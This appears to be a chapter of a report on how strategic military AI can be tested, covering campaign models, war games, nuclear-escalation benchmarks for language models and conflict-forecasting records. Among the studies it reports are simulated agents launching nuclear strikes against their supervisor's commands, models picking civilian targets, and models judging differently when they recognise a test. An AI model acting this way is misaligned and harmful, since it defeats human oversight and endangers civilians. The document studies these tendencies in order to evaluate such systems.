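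### Opponents who adapt

Forecasts can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Most long-range forecasts of US energy use made between 1950 and 1980 were too high, and forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently the economy would use energy in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s. In *My webinar for DOE + EPA today* (2016), Koomey argues that predictions can be accurate when a system's structure is consistent and there are no surprises. Physical systems can have that consistency, but virtually no economic system does.

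A rival state has reason to make itself hard to predict. If it learns that an AI adviser treats cancelled military leave as a sign of attack, it can cancel leave for several exercises until the staff using the adviser ignore the sign. Egypt had held many exercises before it used a large one in October 1973 to hide its preparations to attack Israel. An adviser trained on the earlier exercises could have learned to treat such activity as harmless.

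However, some of what the adviser needs to predict changes slowly. A railway can carry only so many tanks a day, and a rival's deception does not change that limit. A forecast of how soon a division could attack therefore has a firmer basis than one of whether its government will order the attack. Rivals also adapt at the tactical level, often faster, because soldiers can build a new kind of decoy in days.

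### Cases that do not fit the level

Several systems have a strategic purpose but produce plenty of evidence, while some tactical systems need repeated testing because the enemy changes.

| Case | Do testers see the outcome? | Comparable cases | What can testers check separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | For test intercepts, but not for a large attack | Few | Sensors, interceptors and software |
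| Air force spare parts | Yes, continually | Many in peacetime | Repairs, deliveries and stocks |
| Launchers among decoys | Usually, after a search | Many, until the enemy changes its methods | Camera, software and crew |
| VRYAN, a Soviet war-warning model | No | None | Input data |
| Ageing nuclear weapons | In past explosions | Over 1,000 past explosions | Materials and components |

Missile defence serves a strategic purpose, protecting a country from nuclear attack, but each test intercept ends in a hit or a miss. These results are hard to extrapolate to a real attack. Suppose an interceptor hits 60 percent of its targets. If misses are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead have a 97 percent chance of hitting it. But suppose one warhead in five comes with a decoy that fools every interceptor, and each interceptor independently has a 75 percent chance of hitting any other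 warhead. A single interceptor still hits 60 percent overall, but four now have only an 80 percent chance. Tests that fire one interceptor at each target would not distinguish between these cases, and they may not include the decoys an enemy would use.

Logistics for a whole air force is also strategic, but parts break every day, so its results can be measured often. Hodges describes DRIVE, a set of programs that scheduled repairs and distribution for US Air Force depots. DRIVE assumed that part failures were more predictable than decades of data had shown them to be. Even so, a prototype was in use at a depot in Ogden, Utah, and early results suggested that it scheduled repairs as intended. Hodges argues that the false assumption doesn't matter if managers can measure the performance of the whole system independently of the model. They might compare how many aircraft are waiting for parts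 with and without DRIVE. But good results in peacetime might not carry over to a war in which parts fail faster and the enemy bombs depots, so Hodges insists that test conditions must adequately approximate those of actual use.

New enemy decoys can also make the drone recogniser's test results out of date. At five flights a day, the 59 straight successes needed for the 95 percent claim take 12 days. If the enemy needs a month to design and build new decoys, the army can use the result for more than two weeks, but a enemy that needs only a week will have made it out of date before the trial ends. The escalation adviser is much harder to test, because even if a rival kept the same leaders and doctrine for ten years, there might be only two or three serious crises to test it on.

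VRYAN was a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security service, used during the Cold War to help warn of a surprise nuclear attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes the model. VRYAN gave American power a fixed score of 100 and calculated Soviet power relative to it from some 40,000 weighted items of data. The weights reflected factors that Soviet specialists thought had been decisive in the Second World War. A score of 60 was supposed to be the minimum for Soviet security, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

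Soviet analysts could check some of the inputs, such as production figures, but had no way to check what a score of 45 meant. The United States didn't attack, which might mean the threshold was wrong or that Soviet weapons still deterred an attack. Hodges noticed a similar problem in models of nuclear exchanges. When a colleague defended the outputs of such models as mere bookkeeping, Hodges replied that only the inputs were bookkeeping, because turning them into results required largely untested claims about nuclear war.

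The reports that officers abroad sent for the wider warning effort, known as RYAN, were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said that Moscow asked for alarming reports and officers sent them without believing them. Historians disagree about how close the superpowers came to war in 1983, and Simon Miles argues that the war scare is largely a myth. Even if he is right, the peaceful outcome doesn't validate VRYAN, whose score suggested growing danger.

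Nuclear weapons themselves are much better suited to testing. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, then stopped. Its weapons laboratories now assess the stockpile each year using computer simulations, inspections of ageing parts and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Scientists can check new simulations against measurements from old explosions because the same laws of physics still apply. But as parts age or engineers replace them, the weapons may come to differ from the designs that the laboratories tested, and the scientists then have to extrapolate.

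Engineers can use archived test data to validate whether a weapon would explode, but not whether possessing it deters an attack. Deterrence depends on what a rival government would have done had the weapon not been there, which nobody can observe.

Whether outcomes can validate a system therefore depends less on its level, tactical or strategic, than on how many clear outcomes testers can score before the system or its opponent changes. If there are few, it matters whether testers can check the system's parts and have a well-tested theory for combining them. It also matters whether the system's output affects the outcome, and whether testers can repeat the case with a different output. Strategic systems tend to do worse on all of these, so the level is still a useful first guide. But an army planning a test should look at the particular claim, because a single strategic system may forecast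 both railway traffic and a president's resolve, and the first is easier to check.

### What an unvalidated model can still do

A government that can't validate a strategic model may still want to use it. Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is a conjecture that the data neither support nor contradict. By this definition, most military combat models were bad when he wrote. He identifies six legitimate uses for them:

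- keeping and summarising data
- running part of a management system whose results people can measure separately, as DRIVE did
- supporting an argument from an easier case to a harder one
- prompting ideas
- illustrating an idea in order to sell it
- training people to behave in a particular way.

Arguing from an easier case to a harder one is especially useful for testing. A RAND colleague of Hodges defended JANUS, a combat simulation, because it exposed exaggerated claims for new weapons. Weapons in JANUS worked as advertised, so combat there was easier than real combat, and a weapon that did badly in JANUS would presumably do worse in war. Hodges points out that this argument can justify rejecting a weapon but not buying one. Similarly, if a single forged press statement misleads the escalation adviser in a simple simulated crisis, its staff have reason to worry about a real crisis with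 many forgeries. They learn much less if the adviser passes this test.

The adviser could also prompt ideas. It might flag that a rival's reserve call-up coincides with a fuel shortage, which an analyst could then investigate. Hodges writes that "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth", and that people are tempted to forget this when a model produces numbers. He imagines his 15-year-old nephew filling in the numbers on a set of briefing charts, and researchers keeping any charts they can explain. These charts would also suggest ideas, at far lower cost than a detailed combat model. The adviser's 30 percent therefore needs support from evidence outside the software before ministers treat it as more than a suggestion.

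Other RAND researchers tried to extend validation to models with large uncertainties. One RAND study of military models aimed to address models of command decisions, whose evaluation had, according to the study, received too little attention. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, accept that planners often work with models whose validity is very uncertain, but argue that such a model can be valid for exploring possibilities. RAND's *Validation of exploratory modeling* applies validation to the research strategy instead of the model. Researchers run many versions of a model, and reviewers check whether the range of versions, the choice of runs and the reasoning from runs to conclusions are sound.

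To test a strategic AI adviser, analysts might build 1,000 versions of a simulation with different assumptions about a rival's leaders, then look for a policy that avoids disaster in nearly all of them. This could reveal that a policy works only if the rival is unusually patient. But if the rival escalates in 900 versions, that doesn't mean escalation is 90 percent likely, because the analysts chose the versions and nobody knows how likely each one is.

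### Data, judgement and the logic of command

Outcomes can show whether a forecast was good, but a decision also depends on what a government values. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make this distinction in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that its usefulness depends on how good the data are and how clearly people can specify their goals. Automation can work well when the data are good and the goals clear, as in much routine administration. In strategy and command, the data are often poor and people disagree about what matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human judgement to become more important as prediction improves, and they expect enemies to attack both the data and the judgement.

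Suppose the adviser's 30 percent estimate is exactly right, and mobilising would prevent any damage from an attack. A minister who thinks an unopposed attack would be five times as bad as a needless mobilisation should mobilise at any probability above 20 percent. One who thinks it would be only twice as bad should wait until the probability passes 50 percent. At 30 percent the two ministers disagree, and further testing of the adviser wouldn't settle their disagreement. Language models can now write fluent comparisons of such harms, but that doesn't give them the authority to make the choice.

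Hunter and Bowen (2023) go further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that command in war requires abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best fits the facts. If tyre tracks lead to a barn that was empty yesterday, a commander may infer that a launcher is inside, even without having seen a similar case before. Machine learning relies on induction, which means generalising from past cases. Hunter and Bowen hold that induction can't replace abduction, so more data and computing power won't solve the problem. They apply this argument to both tactical and strategic command, which would make the distinction between the two largely irrelevant.

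Their point about novelty is strong, because deception works by making the usual inference wrong. But how a system learns doesn't settle what it can do. A language model learns by predicting text, and much of that text is people explaining things. In *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2020), Bhagavatula and colleagues tested abduction directly by asking machine-learning systems which of two explanations better connected two events in a short story. The best system was right 69 percent of the time, against 91 percent for people. By 2021 another system, UNICORN, had reached 87 percent. Choosing between two explanations of an everyday event is much easier than command, but this progress is hard to reconcile with the view that more data and computing power can't help.

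Hunter and Bowen also describe undecidability as the biggest hurdle. They cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering, which implies that no algorithm can work out the result of every possible position. But a player can win most games without such an algorithm. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 although nobody had solved chess. Human commanders face the same limit, since they can't calculate the result of every possible war either.

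More recent evidence on military planning is mixed. In the MA-Bench study, language models did much worse on requirements that called for inference than on those stated outright, and Hunter and Bowen could reasonably cite that gap to support their argument. But the models still met a third of the ones that called for inference, which is hard to explain if they couldn't do the necessary kind of inference at all. Hunter and Bowen also wrote about "narrow" AI, and that term fits the drone recogniser better than it fits a language model that can summarise intelligence, write code and propose explanations.

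An army could test Hunter and Bowen's claim about tactical command in a series of exercises. Human officers and an AI system would command similar battalions against the same opposing unit, which would be free to invent deceptions that neither had met before. If the AI did well against familiar tricks but repeatedly failed against new ones that the officers saw through, this would be good evidence that the claim holds for current systems, though not for all future ones. Neither Hunter and Bowen nor the optimists they criticise could run a comparable test for a nuclear crisis.

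## War games and crisis simulations as tests of strategic AI

A government can't stage a nuclear crisis to test an AI adviser, but it can simulate one in a war game. Armed forces have long used war games and computer models to study wars that haven't happened, and researchers now put language models into the same kinds of games. People relied on simulated wars that nobody had checked against real ones long before language models existed, and the results were not encouraging.

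### Campaign models and the base of sand

A campaign model is a computer program that simulates days or weeks of fighting between large forces. Planners use it to estimate, for example, whether holding a front would take ten divisions or twelve. The model is usually built around a calculation of attrition, the rate at which each side loses troops and equipment.

The best-known attrition equations come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published them during the First World War. Suppose two forces of *A* and *B* soldiers shoot at each other, and each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

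dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Here *a* and *b* measure how deadly each side's soldiers are. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If both sides start with 1,000 soldiers and *a* equals *b*, they destroy each other. If *a* is 10 percent higher than *b*, the first side wins with about 300 survivors, and if it is 10 percent lower, the first side is wiped out. Nobody can measure an army's deadliness that closely before a war, so the model's predicted winner depends on a guess.

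Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, argued that the US Department of Defense had built many of its combat models on guesses. They drew on a workshop of scientists who had built such models. They wrote that the department spent little on collecting evidence about how combat works. Its ground-combat simulations typically calculated attrition in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes, although history suggests that these three factors largely decide wars. An organisation might accept a new model because it reproduced the old one's answers faster.

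These weaknesses affected both officer training and policy advice. Officers who played theatre-level games concluded that an attack fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models understated the effects of surprise and manoeuvre. In early 1989, when NATO policymakers wanted to know how few divisions could still defend the alliance after deep arms cuts, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground offensive to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, most analysts were using models that dealt almost exclusively with American forces on the defensive.

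Davis and Blumenthal chose these examples to persuade the Pentagon to create an office of military science, and they acknowledged that modellers had also had successes. Still, a threefold spread in the answers to one question is hard to dismiss. Their complaint about weak checking has also persisted, and Christopher Lawrence makes a similar one in his criticism of face validation.

They wanted planners to keep using models, but less as "answer machines" and more as a way to summarise what is known and explore what might happen. They noted that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relationship to who won. Models that also account for terrain, preparation and training fit past battles much better. But some of those values may be unknown until the fighting is over, so a model that explains a battle well afterwards can still be a poor guide beforehand.

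### What a war game can show

In a war game, people make some or all of the key decisions. They give orders, an umpire or a computer works out the consequences, and play resumes. A computer does this by running a combat model, so a war game can have the same weak foundations as a campaign model.

War games are good at exposing problems that planners hadn't thought of. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him, and a live opponent supplies some of them. Suppose a crisis staff plays a game in which the rival cuts an undersea cable, and the players discover that no ministry has the authority to respond. That discovery is valuable even if a cut cable is unlikely, because the gap in authority exists outside the game.

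The outcome of the game is much less informative. A game may end in war because of the umpire's rules, one player's temperament, or the players' knowledge that nobody will actually die, and other players might have found a settlement. A single game that ends in war is statistically consistent with war in anything from 3 to 100 percent of such games. More games would narrow that range, but organisers rarely run enough of them because assembling several dozen officers for three days is expensive.

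Language models make crisis simulations easy to repeat, because a model can play both sides hundreds of times. As with the drone simulator, though, extra runs don't correct errors in the rules.

Games with language models could be used to support three claims about a system like the escalation adviser: that it gives consistent answers, that it behaves as human players do, or that it gives good advice. The first two can be true without the third. For example, a program that always answered "30 percent" would be perfectly consistent but useless.

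### Escalation among simulated countries

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design of an influential early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. One language model played eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model wrote up the consequences, much as an umpire would. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in total.

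The team scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. On this scale, a country that took 30 steps towards peace and then launched one nuclear attack would score zero in total. The average score therefore needs to be read alongside a count of the worst actions.

All five models escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on human feedback, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most models produced some.

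Developers have since replaced all five models Rivera tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, and that some simulated agents disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. These results support the general concern but don't update Rivera's scores, and the 12 models are now old too.

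Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reran Rivera's neutral scenario to see whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. First they lowered its temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Then they set the temperature back to 1 and told the model to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before it acted. This cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

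The reductions are large, but each treatment had only ten runs. If none of ten games includes a nuclear attack, the true share of games with one could still be as high as 26 percent. If fewer than 50 words can halve a model's escalation, a similarly short text from another user might double it. The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge, so a country that gave up its territory without protest would have scored very well.

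### Benchmarks without right answers

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions with answers a computer can mark. MMLU tests knowledge, for example, and HumanEval tests programming. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that such benchmarks are a poor guide to military planning, where questions rarely have a single correct answer. Benjamin Jensen's team at CSIS makes the same point about strategic decisions, and built a benchmark that records which choices models tend to make without marking them right or wrong.

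The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark was published in 2025. According to Elbaum and Panter, it tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and collected 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. The models played named states and chose from fixed responses. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

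CSIS and Scale AI followed it with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The team changed the state and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

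The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. This time the models were least aggressive when advising the United States, with an average of 10 percent, and most aggressive when advising North Korea, with 31 percent. The first benchmark alone might have suggested the opposite ranking. The two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and questions, and a model's answers could portray the United States as quick to use conventional force but slow to make nuclear threats.

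Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences biases. Some states have a policy of threatening early nuclear use, as Pakistan does to deter a conventional attack. A model that gave every state the same advice might be failing to account for their policies.

The fixed options also affected the results. In the arms control questions, models could only cooperate or refuse, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time. When the team added "None of the above" to a few of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. Some of the refusals may therefore have occurred because conditional cooperation wasn't an option.

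### Asking the same question again

The benchmark tests consistency directly by giving each model every prompt five times, changing only the order of the options. A model's five answers were all the same on 43 percent of the escalation prompts overall, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the escalation prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices.

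Suppose a model gives its usual answer to every question 84 percent of the time. Five answers in a row will then match on about 42 percent of questions, close to the 43 percent figure. An official who asks once will get an unusual answer about one time in six, and won't be able to tell from the answer that it is unusual. The models' real inconsistency probably varied more by question, with some nearly always getting the same answer and others close to a coin toss.

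The 380,000 answers make these rates precise for the 76 escalation scenarios, but the rates are a weaker guide to crises in general, because two specialists wrote all the scenarios and running the same prompt five times doesn't add new ones. Military officers judged a sample of the scenarios to be valid, but they didn't review the answers.

Lowering the temperature would make a model more consistent, though not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

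### Deadlines, rules and language

War games can show how a model responds to an opponent, which a one-off question can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

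On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. A country won outright if it gained a large enough lead in territory. Simulated accidents sometimes replaced a model's action with a more escalatory one.

Payne reports that 95 percent of the games crossed his threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than enemy cities. Claude often threatened all-out nuclear war but never started one, while Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe action it had chosen. An evaluator who looked only at how the games ended would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5.2 chose all-out nuclear war.

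None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made concessions harder to learn than escalation. His rules may also partly explain it, because the side that took the more escalatory action on each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that made a concession therefore tended to lose territory, and earlier turns gave a model evidence that restraint had the same effect. The AI pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials similarly tended to make head-on attacks that suited the scoring.

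Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. With so few games, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so Payne can't completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also escalated further in the games with deadlines, where the median of its most extreme action in each game rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere beyond a threat of all-out nuclear attack.

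Newer models have since replaced all three of Payne's. Other researchers have tested GPT-5.2, but in different situations, so they haven't repeated his experiment. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision, the last move of a game against a country without nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected to win, that a launch would win at once and that the other side couldn't retaliate, but didn't mention civilians. Touchent also varied who was ahead, translated the prompt into three other languages and ran each combination 30 times.

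| Study and situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, advice in 76 crisis scenarios | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, games without a deadline | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Crossed it in every game |
| Touchent, last move against a country that can't retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

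Part of the difference arises because one figure counts individual choices and the other counts whole games. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 percent of turns would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. This can't explain the whole rise from under 2 percent to nearly 100 percent. Touchent designed the game so that launching was always the winning move, and GPT-5.2 usually launched. A claim about how escalatory GPT-5.2 is therefore means little unless it specifies the situation.

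Other models responded to details that a planner might think irrelevant. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English, up from 40 percent without that instruction, and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, which is plausible but untested. A ministry can't assume that tests in English apply to a system it uses in Japanese, or the reverse.

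Jensen and colleagues found smaller effects when they added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. The scenarios already described a serious crisis, so a further warning may have added little.

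### Comparing models with human players

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models the same US–China crisis scenario. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Touchent quotes weaker wording from the paper, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes in the scenario. Developers have also since replaced that generation of models.

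A comparison with newer models is less reassuring about how closely they resemble people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four exercises that US university students had played, three on international crises and one on a wildfire. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, with three to six options for each. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same briefings and options.

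The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, which is about the same as the second-round figures. The study doesn't repeat Lamparth's, because its players were students rather than experts. It does suggest that a model can resemble people on the opening move and then diverge from them as a crisis develops.

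The first round produced only 63 student choices, about one for each role and type of action, which is too few to show how often two groups of students would agree with each other. Without that figure, even 54 percent is hard to interpret. A model that agreed with one group half the time would be as typical as any student if two groups given the same role also agreed half the time, but an outlier if they agreed nine times in ten.

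*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves with how real states behaved in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This avoids the artificiality of comparing models with people playing a game, but it still tests how closely the models' moves resemble what states did.

### Resemblance is not good judgement

A model that agrees perfectly with human experts may still give bad advice, because nobody has validated the experts' judgment. Hardly any of them have managed a nuclear crisis, and in a game they know that nobody will die. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the highly experienced US Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, not knowing that Soviet forces there already had tactical nuclear weapons. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. An AI adviser that agreed with the chiefs would have passed a test that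 compared it with experts, but following its advice might have started a nuclear war.

Experts also disagree. Jensen and colleagues decided not to collect human answers for their benchmark, partly because doing so would have required a wide range of people. Solopova and colleagues state that similarity to human choices doesn't measure the quality of a strategy. The studies therefore provide evidence about consistency and some evidence about resemblance to people, but they can't show that a model's advice is good.

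War games and crisis simulations can sometimes show that a strategic AI makes bad decisions. Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions and measured how often they chose civilian targets. The laws of war prohibit attacks on civilian objects, so he could tell that some choices were unlawful without knowing how the war would have ended. All three models chose civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.9. The average number of civilian casualties that Drinkall assigned to the models' choices rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late.

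The difference between Llama and Gemini would matter to an army choosing between them. But a model that never picked a civilian target would have avoided only one kind of serious error, and could still recommend a disastrous campaign. Drinkall does not claim to have measured the models against right answers, or to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. Developers have since released successors to the three models, and none of the later studies covered here repeats his test on them.

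### The case for looking for dangerous tendencies

Most of the researchers who run these games don't claim that a good result would certify a model. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues oppose the idea. The researchers worry that models will shape the assessments and options that leaders see, and they want to find dangerous tendencies before that happens.

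War games are useful tests because, like red teams, they can reveal a dangerous tendency, though they can't rule one out. If an AI adviser never recommends bombing a hospital in 1,000 simulated crises, testers can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent in that game, and a real crisis may include something the game left out. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem raised by the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026).

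The defence is weaker when people disagree about what counts as dangerous. A nuclear threat might start a war or prevent one, so a high escalation score isn't necessarily a fault. People can object much more easily to a model that launches weapons against its supervisor's orders, or one that gives conflicting answers to the same prompt. On 11 percent of the escalation prompts in the nuclear benchmark, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear threat or strike in another. At least one of those recommendations must have been poor advice, so a minister shouldn't rely on a single run, even if people disagree about which recommendation was wrong.

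Elbaum and Panter would answer that better instructions can correct many of these tendencies. They may be right, but evaluators would then have to test the system with those instructions. Jensen and colleagues likewise recommend testing separately any model in actual use, because its instructions, documents and tools may change its behaviour.

The escalation adviser's staff could run such a test without knowing any right answers. Suppose they add a line to 50 crisis files saying that ministers must decide within the hour, and the adviser's average estimate rises from 30 to 55 percent. The staff can't tell whether either figure is accurate, but they have found a fault, because the rival's troops haven't moved and its leaders don't know about the deadline. The staff could keep deadlines out of the files, or ask the developer to fix the adviser and then rerun the 50 files along with some new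 ones.

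## Forecasting records and historical cases as partial tests

An imagined nuclear crisis has no real outcome to check an answer against, but many smaller questions are settled within weeks. The escalation adviser could estimate whether a ceasefire will last the month, or whether a past border dispute led to fighting, and its staff could compare the estimates with what happened. Such comparisons are the main empirical reply to the claim that strategic AI can't be checked.

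Many intelligence analysts dislike being judged by the accuracy of their forecasts. MITRE, a US research organisation, lists their objections, including that an excellent analysis can still produce a wrong forecast. That is true of any single forecast, but luck largely cancels out over several hundred, so a poor record over that many indicates a problem with the analyst or program.

### Calibration and the Brier score

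A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose three of ten crises escalate. Forecaster A gives every crisis a 30 percent chance. Forecaster B gives 60 percent to five crises, including the three that escalate, and 0 percent to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help ministers see which crises are more likely to escalate.

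The Brier score reflects this difference. For each forecast, evaluators subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

A: (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21

B: (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.12

A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

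There is no fixed passing score, because some questions are harder than others. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024) that even someone who knows a coin is fair can't say how the next toss will land. If the true chance of escalation is 30 percent in every crisis, nobody can expect a Brier score better than 0.21. Evaluators therefore use the same questions to compare forecasters with each other and with a simple rule, such as always predicting that nothing will happen.

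A forecast of no war is hard to beat when wars are rare. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) tested a well-known statistical model of how civil wars start by using it to forecast the years 2000 to 2009, although its creators had designed it to explain civil wars rather than forecast them. The model's Brier score was 0.029, close to the perfect score of zero. But there were only 33 outbreaks in roughly 1,300 country-years, so giving every country a zero chance of war would have scored slightly better, at 0.025. When Ward and colleagues treated any probability above 10 percent as a warning, the model caught 15 of the 33 outbreaks, and about 95 percent of its warnings were wrong.

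Rare events also inflate percentage accuracy, as they did for the drone recogniser. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* covers 25 countries in which crises occurred in about 6 percent of half-month periods. The model's accuracy usually exceeded 90 percent, but always forecasting no crisis would have been about 94 percent accurate. The model's precision and recall were too low for practical use.

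### ICEWS

DARPA started the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) in 2007 to help US military commands anticipate unrest. According to Parus Analytics, the programme had $40 million in funding for 2007–2011 and aimed for 70 to 80 percent accuracy, 6 to 24 months ahead. Software converted news reports into records of who had done what to whom. Schrodt (2012) quotes the programme's manager, Sean O'Brien, as counting 6.5 million stories for 1998 to 2006. Statistical models combined these records with data on matters such as national income, elections and the exclusion of ethnic groups from power.

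The published results look very different depending on what is measured. *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest* (Shachtman, 2011) cites an article by O'Brien in which ICEWS placed 4 of 16 upheavals in the right quarter and 9 of 16 in the right year. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) reports on models that a Duke University team built for ICEWS to forecast five kinds of crisis, from ethnic violence to international disputes, in 29 countries up to three months ahead. On data not used to fit the models, the Brier scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.08.

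Both results could be right, because O'Brien's figures concern the timing of particular upheavals, while the Duke scores cover every country in every month, including many months in which an insurgency or a peace continued. O'Brien's figures are more relevant to a commander who wants warning of a change.

In both cases, people who ran or built the system measured its performance. The Duke team acknowledged that it had adjusted its models to do well on the test data as well as the training data, so the test was no longer fully independent. It therefore made further forecasts of insurgency in early 2011 and checked them against data that had not been used to build the model.

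The Philippines and India ranked highest for risk, and both had insurgencies. Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia also ranked high and had some insurgent incidents, though the project didn't classify them as having an insurgency. The team counted only Nepal as a false alarm and only Cambodia as a miss, though it suspected that the incident in Cambodia was part of a border clash with Thailand. These judgements are reasonable, but the team made them after seeing the outcomes, whereas an outside evaluator would have fixed the scoring rule first. By the project's own classification, only two of the six high-risk countries had an insurgency.

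Individual successes and failures are weak evidence of how well ICEWS forecasts. Critics blamed it for missing the Arab Spring, but Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013) notes that it covered only Asia at the time. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest* credits it with helping analysts foresee Paraguay's political crisis of June 2012 three months ahead. Judging that success requires knowing how many other countries were the subject of the same warning and stayed calm.

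### Raven Sentry

Forecasts of frequent attacks are easier to score. US intelligence staff in Afghanistan developed Raven Sentry to warn of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres, and used it in 2020 and 2021. It drew on unclassified material, including news, social media, weather data, commercial satellite images and records of earlier attacks.

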